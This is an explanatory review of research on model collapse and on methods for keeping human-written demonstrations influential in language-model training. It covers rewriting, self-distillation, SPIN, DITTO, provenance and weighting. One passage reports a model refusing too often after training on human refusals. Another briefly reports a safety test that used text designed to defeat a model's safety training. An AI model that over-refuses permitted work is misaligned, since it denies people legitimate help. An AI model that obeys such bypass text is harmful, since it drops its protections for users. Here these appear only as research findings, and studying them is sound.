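Developers also train models on the output of each other's models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, model this as a network. Two models that learn only from each other will collapse. If one of them also learns from a steady source of human data, neither collapses, because the human data reaches the second model through the first. But a model that learns from human data can still collapse if it also learns from a model that human data doesn't reach, either directly or through other models. Like the proof about accumulation, this result concerns random error, so it doesn't rule out the spread of a shared style.

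### How closely the experiments match practice

Only three of the main experiments measured the likelihood of text that people had written.

| Study | Original text | Rounds | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Human answers | 1 | Likelihood of human text |
| Kang and colleagues | Web pages | 1 | Likelihood of mostly human text |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Wikipedia | 9 | Likelihood of human text |
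| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up to 10 | Likelihood of machine-written text |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Stories by Mixtral | 1 | Likelihood of machine-written text |
| Kovač and colleagues | Social media and Wikipedia | 20 | Quality and variety of output |
| Guo and colleagues | Mixed web text and books | 10 | Grammar and vocabulary of output |

Of these studies, only the one by Shumailov and colleagues followed the likelihood of human text over many rounds. It used a model with 125 million parameters, beam search and at most a tenth of the original data. Repeated fine-tuning can also change a model regardless of who wrote the text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) controls for this by training one model repeatedly on the same human-written biographies, but it studies social bias instead of likelihood.

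Developers of leading models keep older human text in their pre-training data, filter what they add and often have a model rephrase human documents. The experiments that pre-train for one round on a mixture of human and machine text are therefore closer to actual practice than the replacement chains, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's unselected output. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may weaken in realistic training. But the web pages that developers now collect as human text contain a growing amount of machine text, and no experiment has tracked this change over several generations of large models.

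Post-training is much closer to replacement. Human answers make up at most a fraction of a per cent of the Olmo 3 mixture described earlier, and other models wrote nearly all the rest. But the effect does not build up in the same way, because developers usually start from a base model trained on a great deal of human text. They also tend to use several teachers, which made human answers more likely in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment. The teachers in that experiment came from different companies and had different writing habits. Today's teachers have often been trained on one another's answers, so a mixture of them may have less of the variety that helped.

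## How can human examples be kept influential in training?

Suppose someone asks whether to lend a friend 2,000 dollars to start a business, and a person replies: "Don't lend it unless you can afford never to see it again. Tell him today, before he starts counting on it." A typical assistant would write several paragraphs of considerations. The content of the human reply is the advice itself, and its wording is short and blunt. The reply also reflects a judgement that the asker needs a decision more than a list of pros and cons. Other people would give different answers, and some would say yes.

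Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on several people's answers to each prompt can teach a model the answers' content, wording, judgement and variety, but it may damage the model's other abilities. The alternatives try to reduce that damage or get more out of each example, but most lose some of what the human answers could teach.

### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made demonstrations more familiar to the model by having it rewrite them. They gave it each prompt with the original answer and told it to write its own response using that answer as a guide. They then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. For maths problems, they kept the original if the rewrite reached a different final answer.

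The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on several datasets, including 2,000 examples from Dolly. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66 per cent of the time. That share fell to 22 per cent after training on Dolly's human answers, but only to about 60 per cent after training on the rewrites. The team also sent harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. The share of safe responses fell from 89 per cent to 27 per cent after training on the human answers, and to about 70 per cent after training on the rewrites.

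Some of this apparent damage could be successful imitation. A judge that favours long answers would mark down a model that had learned to write answers as short as Dolly's. The safety test searched for set phrases, so it could miss a refusal worded in an unfamiliar way.

A rewrite of the lending advice would probably be longer and warmer. It would keep the content only if the model copied it faithfully. Advice has no final answer that a program could check, so "don't" could easily become "consider whether". The rewrite would also lose the original wording. In the noon-meeting example, people write "start", "begin" and "open" in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. A model that treats the three as synonyms would rewrite them in its own proportions of 90, 8 and 2, so training on the result would teach it nothing about how people choose between them.

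Rewriting takes little extra computation, about one generated answer per example. A developer can also keep some of the originals. When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers, forgetting decreased as the share of rewrites rose.

Developers sometimes drop the human text and keep only the rule behind it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests with preference pairs. In one, a person wrote the preferred refusal, and in the other, the model wrote it by following instructions in its system prompt. The human refusals had high perplexity, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The model's own refusals had neither side effect, so the developers used those.

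### Showing the demonstration only to a teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a demonstration without training on its text. One model takes two roles, student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question, the demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way. It only computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training.

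The researchers show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = ln p(answer | question, demonstration) − ln p(answer | question)

An answer earns a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. If the demonstration is the blunt reply about the loan, "Only lend what you can afford to lose" should score well even though the person never wrote that sentence, while "It's generous of you to consider this" should score badly.

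With a demonstration in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for every request in a test, compared with 42 per cent without one. Its output then differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by ordinary SFT. In another experiment, models learned about natural disasters that happened after their training data ended. On questions that depended on these facts only indirectly, models trained by self-distillation answered 98 per cent correctly, and those trained by SFT 80 per cent.

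Self-distillation can also help when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without worked steps. Ordinary SFT shortened the model's responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7 per cent.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

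Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to use the method to make large changes in how a model writes, such as getting a model without explicit reasoning to reason at length. Teaching a distinctly human style might be similarly difficult. They measured accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how much of a demonstration's wording the student picks up. Students did pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. The researchers suppressed these phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. In the lending example, this would also keep the student from learning to open with "Don't".

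Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, explain why much of a demonstration's influence is lost. Once the student has drifted into generic text, the teacher has to continue the same passage, so its predictions mostly match the student's. On science questions, their predictions differed 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. The researchers therefore let the teacher write the next token wherever the two differ strongly. This nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary self-distillation with 38 to 69 per cent fewer training tokens. In a test of forgetting, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points instead of 4.5.

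*iSDFT* (2026) treats moving the student all the way to the teacher as an extreme and proposes a milder target. This would presumably also give the demonstration less influence.

In July 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found more serious problems with a closely related method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, they trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. The self-distilled model learned from a teacher that could see feedback or a correct solution. After the maths stage, it solved 56.4 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 44.7 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning. After all four stages, its maths score had dropped to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, down from 48.9 per cent before any training. The model trained by reinforcement learning finished above its starting point in every category. When the teacher's weights followed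 the student's more quickly, the self-distilled model collapsed after the third stage.

Wang and colleagues trace some of this to the teacher favouring one correct answer over others. In the earlier example of a checker that rejects "start", the closest acceptable mix (80 per cent "begin" and 20 per cent "open") was 2.3 nats from the original model. A teacher given a demonstration with "open" might put 60 per cent on "open" and 40 per cent on "begin", which is about 2.7 nats away. The extra 0.4 nats doesn't make the answers more correct, and the researchers expect it to add to forgetting. But it comes from the person's choice of word, so a developer who wants to preserve human wording may accept it.

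### Ranking human text above the model's own

A developer can also leave the demonstration unchanged and use it as the better answer in a preference pair, with an answer from the model as the worse one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that does this repeatedly, starting from a model that has been through SFT. In each round, the model answers the prompts in its training set, and a formula like DPO's trains the next version to favour the demonstrations over those answers. That version then writes the answers for the next round.

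With perfect optimisation, each round gives

new probability ∝ old probability × (human probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

where λ controls the size of the step. With λ at 2, the first round would take "start" from 0.90 to 0.75, "begin" from 0.08 to 0.17 and "open" from 0.02 to 0.07. Further rounds approach the proportions among people, so in theory SPIN preserves both wording and variety.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas extra passes of supervised fine-tuning added less than a point. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's models wrote them, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from people.

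The method can also be unstable. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) argues that SPIN's objective can rate every model as equally good. For example, if the model's answer is identical to the person's, their scores cancel out regardless of what else the model has learned. *SPACE* (2025) tries to prevent such problems by scoring human and generated answers separately instead of only by their difference.

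*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to fewer than ten examples from one person. Its method, DITTO, starts with a short round of SFT, then has the model write many answers. It ranks the demonstrations above all of the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones. These rankings can turn a handful of examples into many preference pairs.

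The researchers trained Mistral 7B to imitate 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to a text by the author. In a separate study, 16 people supplied four example emails each and judged new emails without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons.

| Method | News articles | Emails and blogs | Study with 16 people |
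|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 82.5% | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same examples | 73.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 62.1% | 51.6% | – |
| GPT-4, shown the examples | 53.7% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with participants' own prompts | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 19.4% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

The participants could start from GPT-4's drafts and often changed nearly half of the text, so their examples were only partly human. Still, the study shows that ranking a few personal examples above a model's own writing can shift the model's style more than SFT alone.

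Training on seven examples took 15 minutes with Shaikh and colleagues' method, compared with 2 minutes for supervised fine-tuning. Some models also lost the ability to program and responded to requests with "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by storing the changes in a separate set of weights, which they switched off for other tasks.

Pairing human text with machine text also risks teaching the model irrelevant differences between the two. In the lending example, the human answer gives different advice from the assistant's, but it also differs in length and tone and has no headings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) sets out a condition for preference data: no feature that the developer considers irrelevant should help predict which answer won. If the preferred human answer is shorter in 95 per cent of pairs, "shorter is better" predicts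 95 per cent of the labels, and a model can learn that rule without learning anything about good advice.

A model can still learn shortcuts from data that is balanced only as a whole. If people write shorter advice than machines but longer stories, the average lengths may match, yet a model trained on the data can learn one length rule for advice and the opposite rule for stories. A reward model in the StoryAlign experiments failed in a similar way when trained on pairs of human and machine stories. Matching the texts in each pair more closely makes such shortcuts less useful, but it also removes some of the stylistic difference that the human text was meant to teach.

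### Preserving the variety among people

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, compared three ways of making assistants write more like people. Telling a model to adopt a persona changed its average style but recovered less of the variation among people answering the same question. Using DPO to prefer human answers over the model's own had a limited effect that varied by subject. Training directly on human answers worked best, bringing both the average and the variation closer to people's, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. Ordinary SFT therefore seems hard to beat for preserving human wording and variety, and the smaller training steps described earlier may limit the forgetting it causes.

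Developers who train on human answers often want only the best ones. Yuan and colleagues tested what models lose from this by training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on forum answers that people had written and voted on. Some runs weighted every answer to a question equally, and others gave better-liked answers more weight.

Suppose people give three answers to the lending question equally often, and votes give those answers scores of 1, 0 and −1. Weighting each answer in proportion to exp(score) changes the shares to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The KL divergence from people's actual answers to this mix is 0.31 nats. Favouring the lowest-scoring answer by the same amount gives the same divergence, because it only reverses the order of the shares.

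The trained models behaved as this calculation suggests. Stronger weighting made unseen human answers less likely, whether the weights favoured popular answers, favoured unpopular ones, or were random. Only weights that followed the votes improved the models' fit to people's preferences. Selecting the best demonstrations therefore preserves human judgement but reduces variety.

In the May 2026 blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, the developer Rosmine announced a method for training language models to match the whole distribution of human writing. The training data were 185,000 web documents, with prompts and outlines written by language models. According to Rosmine, a model trained this way on people's advice should be blunt about as often as people are. Rosmine offers a training service based on the algorithm but keeps the algorithm secret, so nobody else can check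 how it works.

The post compares 14-billion-parameter models on several measures. In the first three rows of the table, the SFT figure is the best Rosmine found for that measure across many settings, which favours SFT. The last two rows give the range for SFT at different temperatures.

| Measure | Ordinary SFT | Distribution Fine Tuning | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in content (MMD) | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0 |
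| Judge prefers the model's text to a person's | 24.5% | 40% | 50% |
| Distance in word frequencies | 0.0039 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Texts with non-English characters | 1–36% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Texts with three sentences in a row starting with the same word | 16–53% | 18.6% | 17.4% |

The first measure applies the MMD formula given earlier to lists of numbers from a neural network instead of counts of grammatical features. A detector also labelled 100 sample outputs as fully human. But stray foreign characters appeared in one text in twelve, and Rosmine acknowledges that a statistical test can still distinguish the model's word frequencies from people's.

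The judge's preference is a doubtful measure of human likeness, because it preferred text by larger assistants, such as Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4, to human text 92 to 98 per cent of the time. A model could therefore raise its score by producing more polished text without writing more like a human.

Rosmine explains the gains by saying that SFT trains on individual examples and so misses information about the whole distribution. This explanation must be incomplete, because SFT's average loss is lowest when the model's distribution exactly matches people's. Training on whole distributions could still help in practice, because data are limited and errors can build up as a model continues its own text.

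### Provenance, weighting and test pairs

To use any of these methods on human writing, developers have to know which texts people wrote, and existing labels are unreliable. SPIN's "human" demonstrations came from OpenAI's models, and DITTO's participants edited machine drafts. Developers could attach a provenance record to each text, listing who wrote it, when, with what tools, and whether a model edited it later. Detectors are a weak substitute because they can miss most of a new model's output. The main difficulty is collecting the records when people write the texts, since it may be impossible to reconstruct them later.

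With reliable records, developers can give human examples more weight. In the Olmo 3 mixture described earlier, at most 0.34 per cent of the examples are human conversations. Raising their share to 10 per cent would mean counting each one about 33 times. If human answers are a third as long as machine answers, as they were in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, reaching 10 per cent of the tokens would mean counting each one about 100 times. At such high weights, a model may memorise particular phrases instead of learning how people write. New human answers cost more, but they avoid this problem and add wording that the old ones lack. In the earlier toy model, a steady share of new human text kept rare words from disappearing.

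Provenance records also let a developer tag each prompt to show whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In the May 2026 experiments, a student trained on two tagged sources got worse at maths only when the prompt carried the tag for another model's answers. Tags might also confine the changes caused by human demonstrations, so that a model could learn human wording without using it when solving equations. This is a guess, because those experiments used only machine-written answers.

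Giving human examples extra weight has no effect if a filter or reward model has already discarded them. To detect this, developers need test sets that pair human and machine texts, with quality rated by people who don't know which is which. The human text should be better in half of the pairs and the machine text in the other half, with similar differences in quality.

Suppose a judge picks the better text 90 per cent of the time when a model wrote it but only 60 per cent of the time when a person did. In the formula that reward models use, these rates correspond to score differences of 2.2 and 0.4. If quality counts equally in both cases, the better text gains 1.3 points for quality and the machine text gains 0.9 for machine authorship. The judge would choose the machine text in 71 per cent of pairs of equal quality. Such a test is expensive because each text needs several careful readers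 and the test set needs new machine texts as models change.

### Is human wording worth preserving?

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on what developers want from people. One view is that human style is incidental and people contribute most through judgements, rules and checks. On this view, a developer could turn the blunt reply into the rule "give a clear recommendation when someone asks for one" and let models write the training examples.

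Results on checkable tasks support this view, since models learned well from rewritten answers and from reinforcement learning. Published recipes also produce capable assistants with almost no full replies written by people. Yuan and colleagues note that people may prefer patient, thorough answers from an assistant even though their own are often brief or incomplete.

The opposing view is that wording and variety carry values that no rubric captures. The person who answered bluntly about a loan might write quite differently to someone whose friend had just lost a job, and might be unable to state a rule that covers both cases. The DITTO study offers some support, since participants preferred emails from a model trained on four of their examples to emails GPT-4 produced from prompts they had written and revised themselves. But the two approaches also used different models and methods. When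 GPT-4 was given the examples in its prompt, it did only slightly better than with the participants' instructions.

Preference judgements don't seem to capture how people write. Yuan and colleagues scored each answer by how much its likelihood under a model rose after the model was trained on human text. Human answers scored higher than an assistant's in essentially every case. Yet in three datasets of human preferences, the score was only weakly related to which answer people chose, and among answers of similar length the relationship disappeared or reversed. A developer who collects only preferences will therefore miss much of what distinguishes human writing. The result also weakens the claim that readers value human wording for its own sake, since they did not consistently choose the more human-like answer.

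The case for preserving human wording is strongest when the goal is a particular voice. In the fiction experiments, trained writers preferred the machine's passages only after the model was fine-tuned on an author's books. These studies measured accuracy, style and preference, so the larger claim about values remains untested. Even if the wording doesn't matter, the variety of people's answers does. If people disagree about lending money to friends, a rubric that rewards one answer removes that disagreement from the training data, however well the model words its reply.

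Yuan and colleagues warn that more human-like models could make impersonation and manipulation easier. A developer might therefore want a model that assigns human answers a realistic probability but doesn't write in a human voice by default.
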